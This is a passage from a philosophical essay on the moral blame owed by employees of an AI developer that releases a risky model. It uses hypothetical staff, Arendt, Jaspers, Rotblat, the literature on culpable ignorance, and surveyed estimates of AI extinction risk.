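This helps with some of the developer's staff. The canteen cook feeds people who would need lunch wherever they worked. C is harder to place, because repairing computers is an ordinary job, but C repairs a cluster that exists to train these models. That makes C more like a mechanic in a shell factory than a cook. A also differs from the munitions worker, because a shell has hardly any peaceful use, whereas hospitals might use the same model that criminals used to attack them. The comparison would be much closer if A's team had built a tool specifically for breaking into computers.

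Philosophers of war also disagree about whether to judge people by their position or by their conduct. Dill and Shue explain in *Limiting the Killing in War* that Michael Walzer treats soldiers on both sides as having equal rights, while Jeff McMahan thinks soldiers can be morally unequal because of what each has done. McMahan's approach is the better model for judging developers, because two people with the same job title, such as "cluster engineer" or "head of pretraining", may have known and done very different things.

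This debate concerns whom an enemy may attack in wartime. Its conclusions do not carry over to questions of blame, because someone could be a legitimate target without deserving blame or punishment. Nor do they justify violence against engineers at a company, however badly they have behaved.

### An indifferent manager and an enthusiastic junior

To test the claim that active participants are always more to blame, imagine two more employees. G manages the release schedule and knows that the danger tests are unfinished. G could postpone the release with one email, at no risk to G's job, but doesn't care whether the company wins the race or whether the model is safe, and leaves the date unchanged. H joined the company three months ago, believes passionately in beating its rivals and spends several weekends polishing a minor feature of the model. H also knows that the tests are unfinished and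 thinks they are a waste of time. If H had objected or stopped work, the release would have gone ahead on the same day.

H is the active participant, who contributes directly to the release and shares the aim, while G only lets it happen. But G seems more to blame, because G had control over the release, knew about the danger, had a professional duty to act, and could have acted with almost no sacrifice. A formula that gives enough weight to shared purpose could still rank H as more to blame, which is a reason to doubt that weight.

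The defense of H is limited, because H wanted the company to skip the tests, which is a worse attitude than just wanting to win. If H had been in charge of the schedule, H would probably have released the model too, and more eagerly than G. H's lesser blame may therefore seem to be mere luck, like that of a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone.

But H never had to decide whether to put patients at risk, so we can't blame H for that decision, and H might have become more careful with a manager's responsibilities. G did have to decide, and had accepted a job that included making that decision. We can find H's attitude more alarming and still blame G more for the release.

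Active participants are more to blame than passive ones when they are otherwise alike in what they knew, what they could have changed and what their jobs required of them. G and H differ in what they could have changed and what their jobs required, and these differences outweigh H's enthusiasm. The verdict could be reversed if H had marked an unfinished test as passed and G had relied on that result after making reasonable checks. H would still be the most junior person on the team, but would have removed the one piece of information that might have led G to postpone the release.

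## Do reluctance and resistance lower a member's blame?

B, the reluctant engineer, works closer to the model than C and knows more about the danger, so the comparison of active and passive participants counts against B. B replies that B never wanted to do the work. This could mean that B disapproves of the project or is under pressure to take part in it, and only pressure is an excuse.

### Disapproval and duress

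Disapproving of the work is different from being under duress, which is pressure that gives an engineer a lot to lose by refusing. An engineer with savings and three job offers may think the release reckless and write the code anyway, though nothing forces her to. F, the other engineer on the training code, might have the same kind of visa as B and love the project. F would lose as much as B by refusing but has never considered refusing, so the visa isn't why F does the work and can't excuse it.

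Some writers think even the worst threats excuse very little. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a 1964 essay that The Montréal Review republished in 2023, Hannah Arendt quotes the novelist Mary McCarthy on a gunman who orders you to kill your friend or die: "he is tempting you, that is all." Arendt concludes that a threat to one's life may be a legal excuse for a crime but is never a moral justification. Duress may still excuse an act it can't justify, though, and most of us would blame someone forced at gunpoint to kill far less than someone who killed for money.

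How much a threat excuses someone depends on how bad the threatened loss is, how likely it is, whether the person could have avoided it another way, and how bad the demanded act is. Fear of losing a residence permit might partly excuse B for writing code for a rushed release, but it would excuse B much less for forging test results that everyone else relied on.

Like B, J thinks the release is reckless, and J would forfeit $2 million in unvested shares by leaving. J may have more money to lose than B. If we measured cost in dollars, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, which lowers blame as the cost of refusing rises, would then excuse J more than B. That seems wrong, because if B loses the job, B's family may have to leave their home, their schools and the country, while J would live much as before, with less money than J had hoped for. The shares are also part of J's pay for the work,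 and if a large enough payment could excuse a wrong, the best-paid participants would be the least to blame.

However, we need to know what the loss would do to the person's life, not just whether they would lose a visa or shares. J might be relying on the shares to pay for a parent's medical treatment. B might have a good job waiting at home and a family who would be glad to return.

B's excuse can also weaken over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Narveson thinks members bear the most responsibility in groups they freely join and can freely leave, and less in groups they didn't choose to enter but can leave. They bear less again in groups they chose to enter but can't leave, and the least in groups they neither chose to enter nor can leave. B's job is close to the third kind, but a visa makes leaving difficult rather than impossible. If B has spent three years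 at the company without applying to another employer who could sponsor the visa, the visa is a weaker explanation for why B is still there.

### Is it worse to know better?

When there is no duress, disapproving of the work can seem to increase an engineer's blame. Suppose engineers B and F write the same code, but B believes the work is wrong and F sees nothing wrong with it. B has the knowledge that blame usually requires, and ignores it. H. D. Lewis held that people are guilty only for conduct they believed to be wrong. On that view, B may be guilty, but F can't be.

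Others have said similar things about supporters of the Nazi regime. Arendt thought the moral question hardly arises for convinced supporters, who could feel defeated but not guilty unless they changed their minds. The philosopher Karl Jaspers, in a dialogue with the publisher Rudolf Augstein published in Commentary as *The Criminal State and German Responsibility*, said that everyone in Nazi Germany could have known that the state was criminal. He added that most people did not make this clear to themselves, and in most such cases he spoke only of political liability, not moral guilt.

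Jaspers seems too generous here. If these people were in a position to know, we can ask why they didn't make it clear to themselves, and some of the answers will be discreditable. The same is true of F:

- If F studied the risks carefully and honestly concluded that the release was safe, F is less to blame than B.
- If F never looked, F is in much the same position as C, and B at least took the danger seriously.
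- If F understands that patients may die and doesn't see this as a reason to wait, F's attitude is worse than B's.

So the argument against B works only when the colleague's clear conscience is honest, and it works best when B is free to refuse. Someone who pleads duress has to admit knowing the act was wrong, since people don't need threats to do what they think is fine. If B stays at work out of fear for the family, B's knowledge that the work is wrong is part of the excuse.

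The effect of B's disapproval on what B does also matters. A person who thinks the work is wrong may warn others, look for a way out or listen when a colleague suggests refusing together. If B has disapproved for two years and done nothing of the kind, it is hard to see why the disapproval should count in B's favour. We might still think better of a B who keeps drafting a resignation letter and losing the nerve to send it than of a B who decided long ago to disapprove and carry on.

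### Obedience and the lesser evil

After the Second World War, many German officials said that they had only obeyed orders. Arendt thought people should ask them why they had supported the regime, instead of why they had obeyed. Children obey because they are helpless without adults, she argued, but leaders depend on other adults to carry out their plans, so an adult who is said to obey an organisation is supporting it.

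Officials also said that they were cogs in a machine and that someone else would have done the job. Arendt accepted this as a description of how bureaucracies work, because they have to be able to replace people. But a court tries a person, and it will ask why the defendant became a cog or remained one. B could face the same question, and the fact that the company can easily replace people who resign doesn't explain why B stayed.

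The more respectable defence was that officials had stayed to prevent something worse. Arendt replied that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil." She also thought the Nazi government used this reasoning to prepare people for worse. It introduced measures against Jews gradually, and at each stage people cooperated because they believed refusing would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. Something similar could happen at a developer without anyone planning it. B accepts one skipped test because a replacement would skip two, and later accepts the second for the same reason. By release, B may be defending a process that B would have refused to join at the start.

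Arendt was writing mainly about totalitarian states, in which anyone who held a public post became implicated in the government's crimes. B can resign without risking arrest, which makes B's support harder to excuse. But much of what a company does may be harmless or useful, and B's work supports that too. Calling B's work "support" establishes that B contributed, but we still have to decide how much blame B deserves for it.

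Arendt accepted powerlessness as an excuse for people who had withdrawn from public life and whom others then accused of shirking their responsibilities. That excuse is less useful to B, who stayed and gave the company several years of skilled work.

### The best case for staying

Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, tests Arendt's argument against the lives of two lawyers who kept their government posts in Nazi Germany. He argues that if someone could do good by staying even there, Arendt must be wrong about staying in less evil institutions. He stresses that he isn't equating those institutions with the Nazi regime.

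Helmuth James von Moltke gave legal advice in the Abwehr, Nazi Germany's military intelligence service, where he tried to make the army obey international law. He argued against criminal orders even when he was alone against twenty-five others, and persuaded some colleagues to oppose them. He also organised resistance outside his job, and the regime executed him. Luban finds no direct contribution to the army's crimes in Moltke's work.

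Bernhard Lösener is a harder case. He was a Nazi by conviction and the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jews. In 1935 he helped draft the Nuremberg Laws, which took away Jews' rights as citizens. He fought for clauses that made the laws apply to fewer people, and later claimed to have persuaded Himmler, the head of the SS, to spare 20,000 Jews in mixed marriages from deportation.

Luban accepts that Lösener probably saved many people but doubts his figures. An exemption on paper didn't guarantee anyone's safety, and Himmler may have had other reasons. Lösener also assumed that a fanatic would replace him, although the superior who would have chosen the replacement was partly on his side. He held the job for ten years and fought these battles only occasionally, so a full account would have to include whatever else he did there.

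Luban rejects the claim that staying always corrupts, because neither of the two lawyers lost his moral commitments. But he thinks people can justify staying only if they keep trying to prevent some concrete harm and have room to manoeuvre, which requires allies or at least silent sympathisers. Without these, Luban says, Arendt is right and it is time to leave. He thinks her general advice to go home is too easy, because although a regime would collapse if everyone followed it, very few people will.

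People who stay to do good also face what James C. Thomson, an American official who resigned over the Vietnam War, called the "effectiveness trap". They keep quiet about today's issue to protect their influence for a more important one, and may do so indefinitely. One precaution is for them to decide in advance what would make them leave. *Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes writing down the red lines that would mean leaving and the warning signs that would mean seriously considering it.

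Luban's evidence doesn't show how often staying works. He admits that both men were unusual, and much of what we know about Lösener's motives comes from Lösener himself. But his conditions help distinguish D from B. D stayed and argued against the release, while B stayed and disapproved but wrote the code at the usual speed, which prevented nothing.

### From private doubt to resignation

Many philosophers exempt members who oppose what their group does. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Feinberg and French among them, along with Howard McGary, whose "dissociation condition" clears people who oppose their community's bad action. This seems right about blame for being a member, but it doesn't settle how to judge someone who opposes the action and also helps carry it out, as B does if B objects on Monday and finishes the code on Tuesday.

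We therefore have to ask what each act of resistance changes:

| Act | What it changes | Effect on B's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Private doubt | Nothing outside B's own mind | None, though it may show some decency |
| Recorded objection | The people who decide now know the danger | Lowers it, mainly by answering the charge of silence |
| Refusing a task | B has no part in that task | Removes it for that task only |
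| Obstruction | The release may be later or safer | May lower it, but may add blame for deceit or new dangers |
| Reporting outside | People who could intervene now know | Lowers it, and may remove blame for failing to warn |
| Resignation | B stops contributing | Removes it for later work, but not for earlier work |

An objection does the most good when it reaches someone who can act on it in time. B might instead write a careful memo, file it, and produce it only after the attack. The memo would prove that B knew about the danger, but not that B tried to do anything about it.

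An engineer who refuses a task is not to blame for doing it, even if a colleague does it that afternoon. But the engineer should consider who will be given the work instead. If the company gives it to a new graduate who isn't in a position to refuse, the engineer has avoided it partly by burdening someone else.

Obstruction can be open or secret. G, who manages the release schedule, could use that authority to openly refuse to confirm the date until the danger tests are complete. If B secretly corrupted the training data, that would be much harder to defend, because colleagues can't correct a fault they don't know about, and the model might then fail in a hospital that relies on it. It would be justified only if the harm B hoped to prevent were very grave and honest methods had no hope of working.

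Reporting outside the company usually breaks a promise of confidentiality, even if whistleblower law protects the report. B can limit the breach by telling a regulator that the tests are unfinished rather than giving customers' data to a newspaper. A serious danger to people who have no other way of learning about it can outweigh the promise.

The value of resigning depends on when people do it. If B leaves while the project is short of engineers, the departure may delay the project, and others may follow. If B leaves the day before the release, when the code is already finished, the resignation shows integrity but hardly alters B's part in what happens next. D's resignation might make the release more dangerous if nobody else at the company would keep asking for tests.

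### The member who voted no

Imagine that a panel of three decides whether to release a model, and one member votes against release and loses. Her job then requires her to make the model available to customers, and she does.

A panel member's no vote counts strongly against blaming her for the decision, though perhaps not conclusively. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, a committee member who voted the right way still received a small share of the blame because she could have lobbied the others. If the panel member knew she would lose and voted no only to protect her reputation, her vote deserves less credit than it seems to.

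Carrying out the decision is a separate act. She can defend it by saying that committees would be useless if members accepted only the votes they won, and that she would have expected the other two to comply had she won. This is a good reason to go along with a decision about office space, or even a product strategy that she thinks foolish. It is a much weaker reason to expose patients to danger, because they never agreed, as she did by joining the panel, to be bound by its votes.

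She may therefore comply when the disagreement is reasonable and the risk is modest. If she believes on good evidence that the release will probably lead to deaths, she should refuse to switch the model on, whatever the vote. If she complies anyway, she is still to blame, but less so than the two who outvoted her, as long as she argued her case properly.

### Safety work that also helps the product

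D argued against the release, but D's work may have made it possible. Suppose D trains the model to refuse requests for help with hacking, and this makes customers more willing to buy it. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that D's safeguards prevent three successful attacks on hospitals in the first year, but customers' greater confidence brings the release forward by a month and leads to one attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

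On balance, D has prevented two attacks. This may well justify the work, but the patients in the extra attack aren't the people D protected. Luban argues similarly that Lösener helped make the persecution happen and also reduced its reach, and that neither contribution cancels the other. D's case is far better than Lösener's, because D never drafted the harmful policy and shared none of its aims. Still, D should care about the extra attack and try to keep the safeguards from becoming a reason to hurry.

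D's presence may also reassure people. Luban describes Friedrich Reck, a conservative German diarist who hated Hitler and followed the news closely. Reck knew nothing of Moltke's legal work and condemned him as one of the men who had provided cover for the regime's crimes. Customers can't see what goes on in meetings, so those who know that D works at the company may assume that D approves of the release. D can reduce this effect by insisting that the company publish which tests it skipped. If the company uses D's name to suggest that it finished those tests, and D doesn't correct this, D becomes partly responsible for the false impression.

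### What a resister may still have to answer for

E resigned and spoke out, but only after three years of writing training code. The resignation is evidence of what E came to believe, but we can't assume E believed it from the beginning. If E had good reason to think the early work was safe, E may deserve little blame for it. If E knew the danger for two of those years and stayed for the money, resigning ended the wrongdoing, but E is still to blame for those two years.

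The philosopher Juha Räikkä goes further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks that opposing a bad practice clears people only if they can do so without supporting another bad practice. A person might do what she ought to do, all things considered, and still share responsibility for what her group does. On this view, D could be to blame for drawing a salary from the company while fighting its decision, even if staying was the best thing D could do. But blaming people who have done what they ought to do leaves them with no way to avoid blame.

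Jaspers's better-known account of guilt offers a way to describe D's position without blaming D. Lieb reports that Jaspers set out four kinds of guilt in *Die Schuldfrage* ("The Question of Guilt"), published in 1946:

| Kind of guilt | What it is for | Who may judge | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Breaking the law | A court | Punishment |
| Political | What one's state has done | The victor | Reparations, or a loss of power and rights |
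| Moral | One's own acts, even under orders | One's conscience, in conversation with close friends | Penance and renewal |
| Metaphysical | Failing in solidarity with other people, as when someone survives a murder that he didn't risk his life to prevent | God | Humility |

If the company pays damages and D's bonus shrinks, D bears something like political guilt, although leaving a company is much easier than leaving a nationality. D is morally guilty only for what D personally did or neglected. But D may also agonize over whether some reckless act would have saved the patients. This is closest to what Jaspers calls metaphysical guilt, which covers even people who did not act because they had no chance of success. Jaspers leaves judgement of it to God, so a colleague or a journalist has no standing to blame D for it. One can accept that conclusion without the theology, because D's distress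 may be a decent response to the deaths without being evidence of a fault.

Jaspers also thought that one person can morally condemn another only in a conversation between people who care about each other. This seems too strict, since the patients' families could reasonably resent the executives without being their friends. People can also misuse his distinctions. Lieb found that the book got very little attention after the war, and that Germans used it more to deflect accusations than to admit their own guilt. A company could do the same by paying the hospitals promptly, calling this "taking responsibility", and never asking who cut the testing short.

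### Rotblat leaves the atomic bomb project

The physicist Joseph Rotblat reluctantly joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and later resigned. He wrote about this in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), part of which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces as *Rotblat Account*. He had joined because he feared Germany would build a bomb first and hoped an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using it.

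In March 1944, at a dinner in Los Alamos, Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat was shocked, because Soviet soldiers were dying in their thousands fighting Germany. He also came to think that the war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready. But he stayed at first. *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that he was "very unhappy" about the work but couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had given up on building a bomb, he asked to go home.

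Security officers then accused Rotblat of planning to give the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. He showed that the main claims in their file were false, but he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, which made him vulnerable. The intelligence chief ordered him not to discuss why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

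Rotblat's reason for staying in 1944 was a justification rather than an excuse. He thought the work was right as long as Germany might build a bomb, and he stopped when that reason no longer applied. B can claim the same justification only if B can name a fact that makes the work worth doing and would leave if that fact changed. Rotblat's resignation didn't undo his earlier research, and he was forced to stay silent, so he couldn't warn anyone or influence his colleagues by leaving. By contrast, James Franck and other scientists at the project's Chicago branch, who had also helped make the weapon possible, kept working and in June 1945 sent the US Secretary of War a report warning of the consequences of using it.

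Holdren writes in *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed. Rotblat recalled that many others stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, while some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan and some feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. This is his own recollection, and once he had announced that he was leaving, he couldn't ask colleagues why they stayed because he was banned from discussing his reasons. He was also modest about his own example, writing forty years later that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

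### When must people resist?

Arendt accepted that active opposition was too much to ask of most people, but insisted that everyone has personal responsibility. So people can have a duty not to take part even when they have no duty to fight. In a company, too, refusing to forge a test result is less demanding than campaigning against the executives.

Like the duty to speak up, the duty to do more grows with the seriousness of the harm, the chance of preventing it and the person's part in causing it. It weakens the more the person would lose by acting. B had a duty to report the danger and look for other work, but if refusing would have ruined B's family, B may be largely excused for staying during the search. J had a duty to stop because J would have lost only part of a fortune.

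People go beyond duty when they accept severe losses for a slim chance of success. Miller's "Heroic" engineer did so when she kept protesting and lost her position for it. A less persistent colleague could have done enough by clearly warning the people in charge. D argued against the release and lost. D would have deserved admiration for also taking the test results to the press, at the risk of a lawsuit and a career, but isn't to blame for not doing so. If D alone knew that the model would help criminals attack hospitals, and the company had ignored every internal warning, nobody else could have warned the hospitals. D would then have had a duty to tell someone outside the company, even if it meant considerable personal loss.

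## How far does uncertainty about the harm excuse?

D could have had a duty to warn the hospitals only because D knew what the model would do. Few people who work on AI know anything so definite, which makes the knowledge condition for blame hard to apply. The worst predicted harms, such as human extinction, haven't happened, so nobody can work out how likely they are from past cases. Experts disagree widely about the danger. An engineer may also see only one component of a system whose danger depends on all its components.

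### Facts, evidence and beliefs

We can judge an act by the facts (including how things turned out), by the evidence available at the time, or by what the person believed. These standards can give different answers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer, K, is deciding whether to release a model now or in a month. Waiting would give the staff time to fix flaws that might let criminals carry out an attack that kills 200 people. Releasing now would save five people by helping hospitals catch medical errors a month sooner. K examines one component, finds a flaw with a 1 per cent chance of leading to the attack, and takes this to be the risk from the whole model. But nine other teams have each reported a separate flaw with the same chance of doing so, in files K could have opened. The chance that at least one of the ten leads to the attack is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. K releases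 the model, and no attack happens.

| Standard | Chance of attack | Expected deaths from attack | Lives saved by releasing now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0 | 0 | 5 | Release |
| Evidence | 10% | 20 | 5 | Wait |
| K's belief | 1% | 2 | 5 | Release |

If only the number of lives matters, K should wait whenever the chance of an attack is above 5/200, or 2.5 per cent. K's mistake matters because K's estimate of 1 per cent is below that threshold and 10 per cent is above it. If an early release would have saved 30 people, it would have been the better choice at either figure. If it would have saved only one, K would have acted wrongly even by K's own estimate.

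The facts are a poor guide to what K should have done. The philosopher Frank Jackson showed why in a 1991 paper, using the example of a doctor choosing between three drugs for a skin complaint. The first would partly relieve it. One of the others would cure it and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first, although she knows that one of the other two would be better. The facts are even less help with extinction, since nobody would be left to blame anyone if it happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could survive when survival seemed unlikely, or die out when the estimated risk was low.

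The evidence seems to make K's choice wrong, but K's belief may excuse it, depending on how K came to hold that belief. The excuse would be stronger if the company had locked the nine files, but still incomplete, because K knew that the model had other components and that the risk from one component was not the risk from all of them.

### How large do researchers think the risk is?

Workers can't look up how dangerous AI really is, and most have to rely partly on other people's estimates. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), wrote in support of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company with a public warning. Hubinger said, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).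 He personally put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". His colleague Samuel Marks, also speaking for himself, added that more senior employees are more concerned.

Some insiders give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50 per cent, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites a reported 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving was one of twelve current and former employees whose interviews the non-profit Palisade Research published. Another was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said at least 10 per cent, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade says the group isn't representative,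 since it found people through its own contacts and safety staff are overrepresented.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger sample. It published its latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it invited 19,874 researchers who had published in leading venues. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after screening. The researchers were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording from the 2023 round. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents put the probability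 at 10 per cent or more.

The survey, by its own account, probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, who publish less than they used to. The response rate was also low, so people who care about the subject may have been more likely to reply. The question covers both extinction and outcomes in which survivors permanently lose control of their future, so an answer of 10 per cent doesn't mean a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies.

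The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives a figure of 10 per cent, for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI advances rapidly by 2030. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. Hubinger, the surveyed researchers and these forecasters were answering three different questions, so their similar figures don't confirm one another.

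Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts estimates of extinction risk altogether. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she objects that scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. An engineer can also see a serious danger without expecting extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the 272 experts who took part in late 2025 judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. Their threshold for a catastrophe was lower than extinction, for example more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

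An engineer who puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent isn't necessarily careless. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that 1 per cent was the 25th percentile in the December 2024 survey, so about a quarter of the researchers gave that figure or a lower one. But even a 1 per cent chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 83 million expected deaths, so anyone who accepts that figure still has to explain what could justify adding to the risk.

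### When is ignorance a person's own fault?

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe. Repairs would be expensive, so he talks himself out of his doubts. He sincerely believes the ship is safe when it sails, and it sinks with everyone on board. Clifford thought him guilty of the deaths because he had no right to believe what he did on the evidence he had.

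Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) examines this kind of case through a doctor who fails to read a medical journal and so doesn't learn that too much oxygen can damage the eyes of premature babies. He later gives a baby too much. He is doing his best for the baby, so any fault seems to lie in his earlier failure to read, which Smith calls a "benighting act" because it leaves him in the dark. Philosophers disagree about whether he is to blame for the injury or only for not reading. K's benighting act was not opening the nine files.

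Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), argue that ignorance excuses far more often than we think. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. She is to blame for her ignorance only if it came from an earlier act or omission for which she is to blame.
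3. If she didn't realise that the earlier act was wrong, the first two steps apply to it as well.
4. So she is to blame only if the chain leads back to something that she knew was wrong when she did it.

This view is less lenient than Lewis's because it allows blame for conduct that seemed fine at the time, if an earlier, knowing wrong explains the mistake. C's later ignorance is no excuse if C once thought, "I ought to find out what these models can do, but I'd rather not know", but C is not to blame if the thought never occurred to them. Rosen adds that we can rarely be sure that anyone knowingly did wrong, so we should rarely be confident in blaming people.

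William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that ignorance can be blameworthy when it comes from arrogance, laziness or contempt for other views, as long as we could reasonably have expected the person to do better. If A laughs at everyone who mentions a risk and so never learns about it, A's sincerity is a weak defence. Zimmerman could ask when A became arrogant and whether A knew at the time that this was wrong. But we don't usually look for such a moment before blaming an arrogant person.

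Elizabeth Harman's objection, in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), applies to people who know the facts but draw the wrong moral conclusion. An engineer who knows that patients may die and sees no reason to wait doesn't care enough about the patients, and the mistaken belief is part of that failure. The objection doesn't apply to C, who lacks the facts.

George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009) describes a harder case, in which a mother leaves the dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A crisis there makes her forget the dog. Many people would blame her, although she never knowingly did anything wrong. Zimmerman and Rosen can answer that she was only unlucky. Plenty of people would agree, so the case doesn't refute the argument.

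The weakest part of the argument is the condition that the person must recognise her act as wrong. K knew that lives were at stake, that the model had other components and that there were files about them. Those facts gave K a strong reason to read the files, and K can be to blame for ignoring that reason even if K never thought it was wrong not to read them. C knew less than K, but anyone at a frontier developer who heard what Hubinger and Marks said in September 2026 has since had a reason to ask questions.

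### What should C and B find out?

K can also use these numbers to work out when asking is worth the trouble. Suppose K admits that there is a one in ten chance that the unread files show a 10 per cent risk, and that otherwise the risk is 1 per cent. K's overall estimate is then 1.9 per cent, which is still below 2.5, so K would release the model without reading them. If K reads them, there is a one in ten chance that K will discover the larger risk and wait. Waiting would then avoid 20 expected deaths and forgo five lives saved, a net gain of 15. Reading the files would therefore take an afternoon and save 1.5 lives on average.

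In general, a person has more reason to inquire when the answer is more likely to change what she does and when that change would achieve more. C can't move the release date, so learning about one flaw in one model may be of little use to C. But C decides whether to keep the cluster running and whether to work for the company at all. To make those decisions, C could read the company's published safety reports, ask someone on the safety team what worries her most, and notice whether the company finishes the tests it promises. This might take a few hours for each major model. C doesn't have to settle a question about extinction that divides the experts. But if C learns that the company has skipped tests, C should look further.

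C might reply that reading the reports is pointless because nothing in them could persuade C to leave. This is correct by the calculation above, but that calculation takes C's refusal to leave as given. If C would stay however dangerous the work was, that is a reason to think worse of C, and it does not excuse C's failure to read the reports.

Asking a chatbot would be quick but not enough. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. Such models learn from human writing, which may include the surveys, so their answers aren't a second opinion the way an independent expert's would be.

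B already thinks the project is too risky, so B has less need to read about the general danger. B needs to check the claims B's defence relies on, such as whether a replacement really would be more careless and whether another employer would sponsor the visa. B also knows things about the training code that nobody else does, and should report them to whoever is responsible for judging overall risk. None of the ten flaws in K's model looked serious on its own.

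Both B and C should be especially careful with conclusions that let them keep their salaries. SMARTmania reports that when Palisade's interviews turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind herself encouraged suspicion because a lab pays her. Being suspicious of one's own views for the same reason is harder but just as reasonable.

### Risks that come to nothing

K may still be to blame even though the release hurt no one. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and she never finds out. He has clearly wronged her, but philosophers disagree about whether the risk also harmed her. Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposure to a risk is itself a harm, while others think that a person is no worse off for a danger that passes without affecting her. We don't have to settle this to blame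 the man, because he showed the same disregard for her life either way.

Imposing a risk on others isn't always wrong. Driving to work endangers pedestrians, but we accept careful driving because the danger is small and most of the people exposed to it also benefit from roads. The danger from AI may not be small, though the benefits could be very large. NDTV reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25 per cent, and that he also promises a world without poverty or disease. The article suggests that the decision to accept such a gamble should be made more democratically. Unlike the man with the revolver, engineers run the risk themselves, but that gives them no better right to impose it on others, just as driving without a seat belt gives a driver no better right to endanger pedestrians.

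Now imagine L, who leaves the same files unread and releases the same kind of model at another company, but this time criminals carry out the attack and 200 people die. Most of us would blame L more than K, even though they made the same choice for the same reasons and only the criminals behaved differently. If people deserve blame only for what they control, K and L should deserve the same amount. This conflict is called the problem of moral luck, which Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made famous in the 1970s.

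Zimmerman's solution is close to Feinberg's verdict on the drunk drivers. L is to blame for more than K is, but not to a greater degree. This seems right. It explains why L's company owes the families compensation and K's company owes none, without implying that K is a better person because some criminals happened not to act. It also allows L's greater distress to be appropriate without showing that L deserves more blame. Williams similarly thought something would be wrong with a lorry driver who ran over a child through no fault of his own and felt no worse than a bystander would.

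Companies are more likely to investigate a release after a disaster. If a careless release has a 10 per cent risk of causing harm, about nine in ten will cause none, so a company that investigates only disasters will miss most careless releases. A record without attacks is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each release carries an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance that five in a row cause no attack is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If the risk is 1 per cent, the chance is 95 per cent. Five releases without an attack are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely at the lower risk, so they should make K somewhat more confident in that figure.

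### Does a rule bind only people who believe in the danger?

According to the blogger Scott Alexander, some people in the AI safety movement suspect that supporting an AI company breaks a deontological bar, a rule against a kind of act even when the act would have better results. A 2026 argument is that if there is such a bar, it applies only to people who believe the company is likely to cause great harm. The reasoning is that a person's intentions matter in deontology, and a rule that ignored her beliefs would really be consequentialist. So a critic who thinks the company is dangerous can't accuse an engineer who thinks it is safe of breaking the rule.

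The argument conflates intending a harm with believing there is a risk of it. B believes the release may kill people but doesn't intend it to. A standard that required an intention to harm would excuse B and almost everyone else in the industry, so the argument has to rely on belief alone.

A rule doesn't become consequentialist by applying to people with mistaken beliefs. Someone who takes another guest's coat, thinking it is her own, has still taken what isn't hers, but her mistake excuses her. A rule against exposing people to a serious risk of death without good reason could work the same way. It could depend on the evidence and apply even when no harm follows, while the engineer's beliefs would determine how much blame she deserves.

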